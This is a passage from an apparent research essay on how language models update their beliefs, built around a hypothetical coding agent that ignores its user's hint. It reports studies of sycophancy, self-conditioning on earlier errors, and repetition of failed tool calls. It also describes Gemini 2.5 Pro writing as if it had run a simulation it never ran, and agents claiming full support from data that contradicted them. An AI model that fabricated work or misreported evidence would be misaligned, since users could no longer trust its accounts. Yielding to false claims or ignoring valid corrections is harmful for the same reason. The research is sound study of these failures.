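This defence assumes that the reasoner can work out roughly how much evidence should change its beliefs. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested whether language models can do this. In its ProteinWorld task, a model has to identify which of eight invented types a protein belongs to. The model receives a prior, the results so far, and the probability that each type would produce each measurement, and it must then state the posterior. The researchers could calculate the correct answer from the same information.

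None of the five open-weight models tested, from the Qwen, Phi and Gemma families, updated accurately without written reasoning. The stronger ones usually picked the right protein but gave it the wrong probability. In a small worked example with four proteins, one measurement should have left the leading candidate at 0.967 and its only serious rival at 0.033. Gemma 4 31B, answering without written reasoning, gave 0.643 and 0.357.

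The same model got both figures exactly right when it could reason first. Three of the five models have a reasoning mode, and with it on, all three came close to the correct posterior however many of the six experiments they had seen. The remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes or answers cut off by the length limit. The models used the right method, though they tended to recheck a correct answer for thousands of tokens.

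Filbry and colleagues also had the models play Twenty Questions, guessing an animal from yes-or-no answers. That game has no external probabilities to compare against, so the researchers checked whether a model's overall beliefs agreed with what its separate judgements implied. Reasoning again helped all three models, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten answers.

In both tasks the models chose their own experiments, so a bad posterior could lead to a bad choice of experiment. A Bayesian agent picks the experiment it expects to reduce its uncertainty most. After the hint, the payment agent's uncertainty is 1.27 bits of entropy, and the one-process run would remove about half of that on average. Repeating the original test would remove almost none, because every theory predicts that it will sometimes fail. Models without reasoning ended up giving the true answer at least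 30 percentage points less probability than a Bayesian agent that chose its own experiments. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B matched the Bayesian agent in ProteinWorld.

A harder version of ProteinWorld has no exact formula and calls for a computer simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this, but when it couldn't run code it wrote as though it had run the simulation, and in one example it gave 85% to a protein that should have had 26%. When told not to simulate, it gave zero to two proteins that should have had 16% and 26%. Zero is the worst possible mistake of this kind because Bayes' rule multiplies, so no later evidence can raise a probability of zero. An agent that rules out the time zone completely therefore can't be corrected by later evidence. When Gemini could run code, it wrote a correct simulation and came within about 1.5 percentage points on every protein.

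Current models can follow Bayes' rule when someone gives them the prior and likelihoods and asks for the posterior, but nobody did either for the payment agent.

### How far a new finding should move a diagnosis

Physicians don't get the numbers either, and medical educators have a test for that situation, called the *script concordance test*. Each item describes a patient, proposes a diagnosis or a treatment, and adds a new finding. The examinee rates how the finding changes the proposal on a scale from −2 (almost rules it out) through 0 (no change) to +2 (almost certain). A panel of experts answers the same items. The examinee earns full credit for the panel's most common answer, partial credit for a less common one, and none for an answer that nobody on the panel chose.

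In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, McCoy and colleagues gave ten models 750 such questions and compared them with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 senior physicians. According to PcMED Project's summary of the study, *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, OpenAI's o3 did best with 67.8%. GPT-4o, which does not reason in writing before it answers, scored 63.9% and beat three reasoning models: o1-preview (58.2%), DeepSeek R1 (55.5%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (52.1%). The best models matched or beat the students on several of the component exams but didn't reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians. An earlier preprint of the work, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, also found that o1-preview scored below GPT-4o, which was a surprise because o1-preview usually scores higher on medical benchmarks.

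The pattern of mistakes is more relevant here than the scores. The models chose −2 and +2 too often and 0 too seldom. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) takes this as a sign that training models to reason at length may encourage premature commitment. It is at least as much a sign of overreacting to one finding, which is the opposite of what the payment agent did. A model could do both if it jumped to a conclusion on the first finding and was then too confident to revise it after the next.

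However, script concordance scores are an unreliable measure of correct updating. Custers (2018), in *The script concordance test*, objects that agreeing with most experts isn't the same as being right, and that the experts never have to explain their answers. If physicians tend to update too little, a model that updated by the correct amount would lose marks. Custers also points out that 0, meaning no change, is rarely the correct answer in probability theory, because evidence about a rival diagnosis also changes the probability of this one. In the payment case, the one-process run gave the agent no specific evidence about "other" causes, yet their probability doubled when the collision theory became much less likely.

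The scoring also rewards caution. In *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores*, Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2018) simulated an examinee who answers 0 to everything. Custers reports that this examinee scored only 0.7 standard deviations below the average of real examinees, while random guessing scored 2.1 below. Some of the models' deficit may come from avoiding 0, even though it scores well.

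*ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) made the test more like a real encounter. Its 787 items, written from 194 emergency cases, present findings in sequence with several candidate diagnoses under consideration at once. Two physicians who rated the items independently gave exactly the same score only 52.6% of the time, so there is often no single correct amount to update by. Extended reasoning again brought no benefit. GPT-5.2's agreement with the physicians' consensus was 0.677 without it and 0.676 with it, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked the diagnoses slightly worse with reasoning than without.

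Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 29 standardised cases in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, and the reasoning models did outperform the others. Mehandru and colleagues note that those cases had fixed answer keys. Together with ProteinWorld, this suggests that extra reasoning helps most when there is a definite answer to work out, and much less when the difficulty is judging how strong a piece of evidence is. Weighing a user's hint about a software fault is mostly the second kind of problem.

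One result from *ER-Reason* suggests that models don't generally disregard good advice. When the researchers added a physician's explanation of what the latest finding meant, every model moved closer to the consensus, and GPT-5.2 with reasoning chose the right final diagnosis in 85.6% of cases, up from 70.1%. The explanations contained no new facts about the patient, though some nearly gave the answer away, for instance by calling one diagnosis the least likely. They were also more detailed than "check the time zone conversion", and they gave reasons.

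### How much should a prior count?

Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, used real intensive-care records to test how a small model, Qwen3-8B, updates its estimate of the risk that a patient will need a ventilator within 24 hours. They changed only the respiratory findings in each record. The estimate nearly always moved in the right direction, and it moved further when the change was larger. Much worse findings raised the estimate by an average of 45 percentage points, but equally large improvements lowered it by only 26.

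Zeng and Zhang treat this asymmetry as a failure, and part of it remained after they allowed for how much room each estimate had to rise or fall. But updates can be asymmetric under Bayes' rule. A sharp fall in a patient's oxygen may be stronger evidence of danger than an equal rise is of safety. We can't call the asymmetry an error without knowing how often patients with each change went on to need a ventilator.

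Another experiment kept the findings fixed and changed only the earlier risk estimate shown to the model. Raising that estimate from 10% to 90% raised the model's new estimate by 26 points. This doesn't show that the model gave the earlier estimate too much weight, because a Bayesian who took it at face value would have moved even more, unless the current findings favoured one outcome by about 25 to 1 or more. But the earlier estimates were arbitrary. When an extreme one pointed the wrong way, the average error was 0.59, compared with 0.33 when it pointed the right way. A model can weigh a prior sensibly and still go wrong because the prior was worthless, and much the same may be true of an agent whose 80% confidence in a collision rests on a first guess.

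### When nobody asks for an update

Agents on long tasks seem to revise their beliefs much less than these experiments suggest, judging by the records of scientific agents that Ríos-García and colleagues analysed. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes an agent that planned its own work and spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on updating a belief. After each result, it moved on to another hypothesis or test without recording how the result affected its confidence. The agent completed the whole cycle, including belief updates, under a protocol that required it to link every change of belief to a piece of evidence.

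An agent can change its mind without writing it down, so a record with no stated updates is weak evidence of stubbornness. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) addresses this by estimating the models' beliefs in two ways, from their written reasoning and from the candidates they chose to test next. The two estimates agreed well. The study then relied on the principle that a rational agent can't predict the direction of its own next update, because an agent that expects to be more confident tomorrow should be more confident today. Entrenched agents break this rule by drifting further towards what they already believe, and overreacting agents break it by swinging too far with each new result. The models overreacted, and the study rules out entrenchment, so failure to revise is not a fixed trait of language models, even in scientific work.

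Zhang and Li provide the clearest sign of a prior outweighing data. They reversed the evidence in biological datasets so that it supported a different answer, and agents built on Claude models followed the reversed evidence in only 61% of runs. On ten questions about genes, they then replaced the gene names with meaningless codes, which left the evidence intact but made prior knowledge of the genes nearly useless. The share of runs that followed the evidence rose from 58% to 93%. Lack of skill can't explain the earlier failures, because the same agents read the same data correctly when they could no longer rely on what they knew about the genes.

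Trusting decades of biology over one odd dataset might still be rational, but a scientist who did so would presumably mention the conflict, and most of the runs that kept the old answer never did. Even when a reversal looked biologically ordinary, such as a shift in the proportions of cell types, agents followed it only 67% of the time. The agents also had to report whether the data supported their answer. Those that kept the old answer claimed full support in 13% of runs, compared with 84% for those that followed the evidence. Many agents that kept the old answer apparently had the information they needed to doubt it but gave it anyway, perhaps partly because the questions were multiple-choice.

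Other work finds the same gap between belief and action. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models earned less in games than they would have by playing the best response to their own beliefs, even where they had already stated those beliefs in words. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents navigating simple grid worlds and concluded that some failures come from how an agent turns information into action, not from missing information. They add that their measurements can't identify the cause of any particular failure.

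It is quite possible, then, that a model can calculate an update when asked but fail to make one unasked. No study here gives the same model the same evidence both ways. This would be easy to test with the payment agent by copying the run just after the hint, asking one copy for the probability of each cause, and letting the other continue. If the first copy answered 40% for the time zone and the second went back to editing the collision code, the model would have weighed the hint properly but not acted on it.

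## The case that a model is held by its own earlier words

A model takes its own earlier output as input at every step, so the user's five-word hint competes with everything the payment agent has already written about collisions. On this view, once an answer or a command is in the context, the model becomes more likely to produce it again, regardless of the feedback. The agent could know enough about time zones and trust its user, and still keep editing the collision code because its earlier text makes more such edits likely.

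Earlier text could have this effect through copying or commitment. In copying, the model tends to repeat text in its context, no matter who wrote it, because it learned in training to continue text, and text is often repetitive. In commitment, the model would treat having chosen an answer as a reason to believe it, which psychologists call *choice-supportive bias* in people. Attributing an old answer to another author should weaken commitment but not affect copying.

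### One answer, visible or hidden

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, tested for commitment with two-option questions, such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. Most of the results come from Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model from Google that got about three-quarters of the questions right.

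After the model answered, the researchers sent it a second message describing the opinion of another language model. The message gave this adviser's accuracy, from 50% to 100%. In one version the adviser had picked the same option as the model, in another it had picked the other option, and in a third the message left out its pick. The researchers had made up the adviser, so they could pair any advice with any question. They also either left the model's first answer visible in the conversation or replaced it with "xx". The model then chose again.

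The researchers measured the model's confidence by the probabilities it assigned to the two options, so they knew how confident it had been in its answer even when it could no longer see that answer. Nobody can run this experiment on people, because people can't forget an answer on request.

Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. When the advice opposed the first answer, the rates were 85.0% and 39.2%. When the message withheld the adviser's pick, the model never changed a visible answer. Showing the first answer also raised the model's confidence in it by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although this added no new information about the city.

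Copying doesn't explain this bias well. When the model was shown a wrong answer as its own in a very easy task, picking the even number out of two, it changed the answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real answers, so it was still using the question. The bias also didn't arise merely because the answer was in the context while the facts had to come from memory. It was about as large with invented cities whose latitudes were all listed in the context.

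When the researchers told Gemma that the first answer came from a different model of similar size, it changed the answer in 31.3% of cases when the answer was hidden and 33.2% when it was visible. Showing the answer no longer made Gemma more likely to keep it. The researchers also told Gemma that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which might have been a reason to discount its answer. But Gemma had no figure for its own accuracy either, and it had still favored its own answer.

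### Too stubborn and too easily moved

Kumaran and colleagues also compared the model with an ideal observer that applies Bayes' rule to the model's initial confidence and the adviser's stated accuracy. Suppose the model is 80% confident in option b, and an adviser with 70% accuracy picks option a. If b is right, the adviser had a 30% chance of picking a, and if a is right, a 70% chance. The new confidence in b should be

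0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.63,

so the ideal observer becomes less sure but keeps its answer. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma reacted to opposing advice 2.58 times as strongly as it should have, on average. At that rate its confidence in this example would fall to about 0.37, and it would switch. It gave supporting advice almost exactly the right weight, at 1.10 times the ideal.

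The table shows the rates of change and the average error in the model's final confidence in its first answer. A positive error means the model was too confident. The 12% comes from the overall average.

| Advice | Changed, answer hidden | Changed, answer visible | Confidence error, hidden | Confidence error, visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick withheld | about 12% | 0% | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Same option | almost 0% | 0% | +0.05 | +0.09 |
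| Other option | 85.0% | 39.2% | −0.30 | +0.09 |

One small model thus shows both stubbornness and something close to sycophancy. It was swayed even by an adviser with 50% accuracy, which is chance level on a two-option question. When the model could not see its earlier answer, it usually switched in response to that adviser's advice unless its initial confidence was above 0.77.

When the model's first answer was visible and the advice opposed it, the two errors largely cancelled, and the model's average confidence was only slightly too high. When the answer was hidden, average confidence was far too low. These averages can conceal errors in both directions on individual questions. Still, hiding a model's first answer may be a poor way to cure stubbornness, because here it mostly exposed underconfidence.

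The balance between the two errors differs from model to model. When the adviser's pick was withheld, GPT-4o changed its answer only 0.7% of the time if that answer was visible, against 35.2% if it was hidden. When the advice opposed its answer, it changed a visible answer 83.8% of the time and a hidden one 87.9%. Seeing its earlier answer did almost nothing to stop GPT-4o from changing it when contradicted, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that earlier text prevails regardless of feedback. In all the models where the researchers could test the link, higher initial confidence was associated with fewer changes of answer. Jiang and colleagues did not find this link for Llama 4 on multiplication.

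These models date from 2024 and early 2025. Kumaran, Fleming, Markeeva and their co-authors published the work in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, with the same two main findings, but no one seems to have repeated it directly on current models. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* tests 19 models on tasks adapted from studies of people, and also reports evaluations that favour the model's earlier choice.

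Related evidence comes from *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), which presents models with the same error either as part of their own output or as text from outside. Its "blind spot" score measures how much less often a model corrects errors in its own text than identical errors from outside. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%, and *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites an average of 64.5% for 14 open models without reasoning modes.

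Models that had just overlooked errors of their own corrected more of them when the researchers made the next word "But" or "However", so they evidently knew enough to correct them. The models may have overlooked these errors without being biased in favour of their own work, because a half-finished solution reads like something to continue, unlike a passage from someone else, which reads like something to check.

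### Repeating a command that has just failed

Agents often issue a command, read an error message and issue the same command again. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) measured how much of this repetition comes from the failed command's presence in the context. The main tests used a simulated office where a model calls tools that manage files, contacts and a calendar.

Gumaan stopped each run just before a faulty call and computed the probability the model assigned to that exact call. Gumaan then added the call and its error message to the context, as ordinary scaffolding does, and recomputed the probability. The call's log-probability rose for all six models, by an average of 17.38 nats, whereas an effective error message would have lowered it.

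A rise of one nat in the logarithm of a probability multiplies the probability by about 2.7, so a rise of 17.38 nats multiplies it by roughly 35 million. The increase is a more modest factor of 2.8 per token, and any exact string of about 17 tokens starts out extremely improbable. Among four candidate calls, one of them correct, the failed call's share of the probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54. If the models had always written their most probable next token, they would have reproduced the failed call exactly on 19% of the test items, compared with 0% before the failure.

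To separate the effect of the repeated call from that of the error message, Gumaan scored the same call in a third context, where a neutral acknowledgement followed the earlier call instead of an error. Adding the earlier call and the acknowledgement raised the log-probability of a repeat by about 14.5 nats, and replacing the acknowledgement with the error message added about 2.8 more. The earlier call therefore accounted for 83% of the effect. The error message also made a repeat more likely, perhaps because it named the tool and its arguments again.

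In a second setting, where three of the models repaired short Python programs, the error message did make repetition slightly less likely, but having the faulty program in the context had a far larger effect. In the office tests, rewriting the message hardly mattered, even when the new version named the argument the model should have used. But a second failure of the same call made another repeat more likely by a further 3.3 nats.

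Recording a faulty call in the context mainly makes that exact string more probable, rather than all similar calls. The original faulty call was 13.7 nats less probable when the context contained a different faulty call than when it contained the original. The correct call also became more probable after the failure was recorded, since it shares most of its text with the faulty one, but by only 4.3 nats.

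The six models are very small, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and their results vary widely around the 19% average. The three SmolLM2 models would have repeated the call exactly on 27 to 43% of items, Qwen2.5-0.5B on 3%, and Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B on none. Within each family, the larger models copied less. A line through the six results reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters, but Gumaan argues against relying on it because leaving out one model can move that point to anywhere between 20 and 79 billion. The study shows that a failed command can influence a tiny model's next call more than the error message does. Whether this happens in the much larger models behind commercial coding agents is still unknown.

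Gumaan also produced the failed calls by altering correct ones according to fixed rules. The models hadn't chosen these calls, so the results are better evidence of copying than of commitment.

### Errors that breed errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, studied a longer run of text. They gave models a dictionary that matches five-letter words to numbers. In each turn, the user names a word, and the model looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet Qwen3-32B, the best model in the first experiment, got through 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its runs.

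Long contexts alone could cause this decline. Sinha and colleagues therefore wrote artificial histories in which a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy still fell as the share of earlier errors rose, an effect they call *self-conditioning*.

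Increasing model size did not remove the effect. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history but got worse as the researchers added errors to it. This bears on Gumaan's results because it shows that a larger model can still perform worse because of errors in its context, even if it copies individual strings less. The effect also depends on the difficulty of the task. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), Qwen3 models of the same sizes kept an accurate count over many turns when they only had to add one each time.

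Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, found a similar effect in more recent models. They placed a wrong answer in the conversation as the model's own earlier reply and asked the same question again. On problems about shapes and their intersections, this cut the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by an average of 37%. They also tested three small open-weight models on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Averaged over the six sets, performance fell by 10 to 42%, depending on the model, after one earlier wrong answer and by 24 to 62% after five.

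Many of the models' later errors repeated the planted ones. Seven small models answered four-option science questions after seeing ten copies of a random wrong answer, and 75 to 99% of their wrong answers matched it. About a third would match by chance. Correct planted answers also narrowed the models' choices. On three of five coding problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the same program in all 50 attempts after seeing one working solution five times.

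Authorship mattered less here than in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment. When the user suggested the wrong answer to the problems about shapes, accuracy fell by 39%, about as much as when the answer appeared to be the model's own. On controversial claims, models reversed their usual position more often when the opposite view appeared as their own earlier reply (28% of responses) than when it came from the user (18%). Models may have followed the user's suggestions out of deference, so the similar drops in accuracy don't prove that both effects have the same cause.

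The method probably exaggerates what would happen in a real session, because five rounds of the same question and answer form an obvious pattern to continue and nobody objected to the answer. The running-sum task gave no corrections either. These studies show how errors accumulate when nobody intervenes, but the payment agent's user did intervene.

### Whether early steps fix the rest

A stronger version of this view is that the opening steps of an investigation determine the rest, because every later step continues from them. Early answers did lasting harm in Pagadala and colleagues' tests and in the conversations Laban and Hayashi studied, which is some evidence for this stronger version.

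The stronger version also implies that a run that begins well should succeed, but often it doesn't. In Ríos-García and colleagues' harder tasks, the opening steps of a successful run helped only when they made up nearly the whole solution. Early text can evidently mislead a model even if it can't guide the model through a difficult problem.

### Reasoning models

Whether models that reason in writing avoid self-conditioning depends on the task. Sinha and colleagues found that Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not self-condition, and their accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier answer was wrong. Asking ordinary models to write out their steps did not prevent self-conditioning. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the reasoning models to produce the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. Another possible explanation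 is that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works out each turn afresh. The written reasoning supports this, since it never referred back to earlier answers.

In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, also changed its answers less often when they were visible (18.1%) than when they were hidden (42.6%), though the researchers tested it on only 150 questions per condition. Wrong answers in the context also harmed Gemini 2.5 Pro's performance in Nam and colleagues' tests, where it could reason for up to 2,048 tokens.

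A running total is easy to recompute from the previous total and the dictionary, so a reasoning model can ignore its record of success and failure. A model can't work out the latitude of an obscure town by reasoning, so its earlier answer may be the best evidence it has. The payment agent falls between these cases. It could examine the conversion code from scratch, but in a long investigation it has to reason from its notes on what it has already found, and those are mostly about collisions.

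### Where the likeness to people ends

People also become surer of an answer once they have given it. In one study that Kumaran and colleagues describe, participants watched moving dots, made a two-way choice about their direction and then estimated the exact direction. Their estimates leaned towards their choice. After choosing between two attractive options, people tend to value the chosen one more and the rejected one less. Committing to a choice saves the effort of continuing to consider every possibility, and it may spare people some regret.

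Models may need no such motive, because the tendency to continue a text consistently could have much the same effect. Models also treat advice differently from people. People usually favour information that fits a choice they have made, and the physicians Ferreira and colleagues observed tried to refute objections before they considered alternatives. Gemma gave opposing advice too much weight and supporting advice about the right weight. But when its answer was visible, its confidence was often too near the maximum to rise further, so a preference for supporting advice could have gone unnoticed in that condition.

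Attributing an answer to another source may not always weaken an agent's attachment to it. Gemma stopped favoring an answer when told that another model had given it, but it had no information about that model's accuracy. Physicians have reason to trust their colleagues, and a wrong diagnosis can survive the handover from one to the next, as with the woman admitted with "heart failure". A payment agent might therefore hold on to the collision theory more firmly if told that it came from an experienced engineer.

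### What this view alone predicts

If an agent persists in a wrong hypothesis because of its own earlier words, then removing or relabelling those words should help even without new evidence, a longer search or more knowledge.

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) suggests that removing a model's earlier replies often does little harm to its later ones. In real conversations, replacing the earlier replies with one-sentence summaries, or keeping only the latest exchange, often gave answers of the same quality with about an eighth of the context. These changes also kept some old errors from spreading. But more than a third of the users' messages made sense without any history, and such messages are likely to be less common in the middle of a debugging session.

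Gumaan tested the prediction more directly. For two of the small models, replacing a failed call with a bare note that an attempt had failed lowered the log-probability of repeating that call by 18.6 nats compared with the standard record. The note contained less information than the error message it replaced, so better evidence can't explain the change. One of the models then worked freely on 24 tasks with short descriptions in place of its failed calls. Exact repeats fell from 31% to 16% of its failed actions, though this difference could be due to chance. It also solved fewer tasks, 33% instead of 42%. Deleting the failed step entirely raised repeats to 80%, because it returned the model to the context that had produced the mistake.

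For the payment agent, an experimenter could make three copies of the run just after the hint, all with the same code, test results and hint. The first copy would stay unchanged. The second would replace the agent's remarks about collisions with a neutral record of the edits and test results. The third would keep the remarks but attribute them to another model of unknown accuracy. If only the second copy opened the conversion code more often than the first, the repeated text would be the likely cause of the agent's persistence. If the third did too, the agent would have kept to the theory because it was its own.

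## The case that training sets how far a model defers

The payment agent may have dismissed its user's hint because it gives little weight to anything users assert. If so, it would have dismissed a wrong hint just as readily. On this view, whether a model is stubborn or sycophantic depends on how much weight it gives to other people's claims, and training raises or lowers that weight without making the model better at telling good claims from bad ones.

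Bayes' rule can express this with one extra number, d, for deference. The odds of an explanation are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. The rule multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the evidence fits the explanation than its rivals. A reasoner with deference d updates like this:

new odds = old odds × (likelihood ratio)^d

In the earlier example, the agent gave a time zone fault a probability of 10%, and the hint was six times as likely if that was the cause as if it was not (0.6 against 0.1). With d = 1, the agent follows Bayes' rule and ends at 40%. With d = 0.2 it ends at 14%, and with d = 2 at 80%. The likelihood ratio reflects the agent's discernment, meaning how well it judges how much evidence a particular hint provides. The claim is that training changes d but not discernment.

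### Sycophancy as learned approval-seeking

The older account explains why d might be too high. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, and a *reward model* learns to predict which reply they will prefer. The language model is then trained to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. People tend to prefer replies that agree with the user, so the reward model can learn to score agreement highly, and the language model can learn to agree even with users who are wrong.

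Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give this account its strongest form by working out when such training must increase agreement with false beliefs. They start from an idealised formula for the trained model:

π_β(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × exp(β r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Here π_base(y | x) is the model's probability of giving reply y to prompt x before this training, r is the reward, and β is how strongly training favours high-reward replies. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

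Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model agreed in 30% of its replies before training. Suppose also that every agreeing reply earns one point more than every reply that corrects the user. Agreement then rises to 54% with β = 1 and to 76% with β = 2. If the correcting replies earned the extra point instead, agreement would fall to 14% with β = 1. The same training can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on which replies the raters favour.

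The formula implies that a model that initially almost never agreed with the false belief changes little, from 1% to 7% in the same example at β = 2. It also implies that hard optimisation can increase agreement even if corrections earn more on average, because a few agreeing replies with exceptionally high rewards come to dominate. In experiments, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia found that rewards often favoured agreement and that the models' behaviour drifted accordingly in every configuration they tried. They cite OpenAI, which attributed a 2025 lapse in its own models to training that put too much weight on short-term signals of what users liked.

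This is a convincing account of how a model could learn to yield too much, but it doesn't explain the payment agent, which yielded too little. A developer might have overcorrected by penalising agreement. Or the agent's persistence could come from another part of training, such as reinforcement learning on single-turn problems, where a model gets no practice at revising.

### Sycophancy in late 2026

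In November 2026, UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, and University College London published a report on how AI models answer questions about climate change. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), the researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models, first with simple disagreement, then with claimed expertise and invented evidence. Every model changed some of its answers, and about eight in ten of those changes came at the first sign of disagreement. Heath (2026) reports in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points.

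These figures are of little use for judging any particular product because, as Illingworth (2026) points out in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, the report names only two of the 15 models and gives no results by model. Illingworth applied the same kinds of pressure in 27 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and none of the three changed its answer at the first objection. But the free version of ChatGPT stopped calling the claim false in five of its nine conversations, four of them after Illingworth posed as a climate scientist.

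Models differ widely in how far they defer. In one part of *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026), a student insists that correct work on an engineering problem is wrong. Gemini 4 Argon judged the work correctly 98.5% of the time, and the open-weight model GLM-5.3-Flash 46.5% of the time. GLM-5.3-Flash gave in on half of the problems it had been able to solve, so weak engineering ability doesn't account for the gap.

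Every objection in these tests was wrong, so a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score. The results can't show whether the models that kept their answers can tell wrong objections from valid ones or would reject both.

### The same claim from different sources

If models agree to win approval, a user's claims should sway them more than claims from other sources, and this effect should weaken when the user can't see the answer. Shapira and colleagues tested both predictions in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* Shapira also led the work on RLHF.

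In one experiment, two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) answered multiple-choice questions. The researchers then took questions that a model had answered correctly and added one sentence endorsing the wrong option that another model found most plausible. They kept the claim the same but varied its source.

Models adopted the wrong answer far more often when it came from an apparently credible source, such as a professor or a textbook, than when the user offered it as an opinion. Results from a lookup tool were especially persuasive, and most models followed a user's report of what the tool had returned nearly as often as they followed the tool itself. An unsupported opinion still had somewhat more influence when it came from the user than when it came from a friend of the user.

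The models also followed a source more often when the prompt described it as more accurate, with stated accuracies of 20%, 50% and 90%. In another test, a credible source and the user endorsed different wrong answers in the same prompt. Models that changed their answer sided with the source more often than with the user, in many cases by a large margin.

Arguments, even bad ones, also seem to count as support. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) found that a wrong suggestion cut models' performance by 34% when it came with a mistaken solution written by another model, and by 11% and 7% when it was presented in two other ways. The payment agent's user offered no argument.

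To test whether the audience mattered, Shapira and colleagues told the models either that the user would see the answer and could respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. The user's false claim shifted the models' answers about as much in both conditions. The models had understood the instructions, because they used them in a separate task where the better choice depended on whether the user would receive the reply.

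This is good evidence that models don't agree merely to please someone who is watching, but weaker evidence that the habit didn't start with approval. If raters rewarded agreement during training, the model may keep agreeing when nobody is there to approve. In both conditions, the researchers also told the models that only correctness would affect their score, which may have removed any incentive to please the user. They present their work as refining the older account, not refuting it.

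### Less sycophantic and less correctable

To test whether models that resist incorrect claims also resist correct ones, Shapira and colleagues added questions that a model had answered wrong, with the user or a credible source now asserting the right answer. These questions made up half of the new set.

| Model | Adopted the user's claim | Adopted a credible source's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
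| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Half of these claims were true. Even if every claim Opus 5 accepted from a credible source was true, it still rejected 46% of the true claims from those sources. Sonnet 5 must have accepted at least 96% of the credible sources' false claims. A test with only false claims would have missed Opus 5's rejection of true claims and made it look like the better model.

By the *ex ante* standard, accepting those false claims may not have been a mistake, because a textbook's answer is good evidence even when it is wrong. Sonnet 5's clearer fault was following unsupported users so often. It did treat the two kinds of source differently, by 20 percentage points, whereas Opus 5 treated them almost alike. Opus 5 had some reason to doubt the textbook claims, because the prompt only mentioned a textbook and didn't include one. That reason doesn't apply to tool results, which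 also counted as credible sources.

Instructions against sycophancy had a similar effect. One told the model to avoid being overly agreeable, and another told it to treat the user's claims as hypotheses and not to change an answer merely because the user pushed back. Both mentioned only the user, yet they also made models less willing to follow credible sources. The drops in sycophancy and in willingness to follow credible sources had a correlation of 0.87 among the four frontier models. The correlation was 0.90 among two small open-weight models, where the methods also included activation steering, which shifts a model's internal state in a chosen direction. With so few models and methods, each correlation is probably based on only a few data points.

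### Removing a thousand weights

Two behaviours can rise and fall together without sharing a mechanism, so Shapira and colleagues looked for the weights that support sycophancy in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B and removed them.

The researchers collected 512 replies in which each model had yielded to a user's unsupported claim or doubt. For every eligible weight θ, they estimated how much less likely those replies would become if the weight were zero. The estimate is −θ × ∂ℓ/∂θ, where ℓ is the model's loss on a reply, which rises as the reply becomes less probable. They protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, then set the 1,000 highest-scoring remaining weights to zero, about one weight in ten million.

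On new questions, this *pruning* cut the share of cases in which the model yielded from 57.4% to 37.5% for Llama and from 51.3% to 29.4% for Qwen. When the user gave an argument for the wrong answer, Llama's rate fell from 89.7% to 55.4%. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size had almost no effect. General abilities such as reading, factual recall and programming stayed close to their original levels.

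The instruction to avoid being overly agreeable lowered Llama's rate on those new questions further, to 21.8%, but it also lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, from 57.0% to 35.9%. Pruning left the MMLU score at 57.7%.

Pruning also made the models less responsive to claims from experts, textbooks and tools, although the researchers had used no such examples when they chose which weights to prune. They measured how much a claim shifted the log-odds of the answer it asserted. The percentages below, calculated from their results, are the reductions in that shift after pruning.

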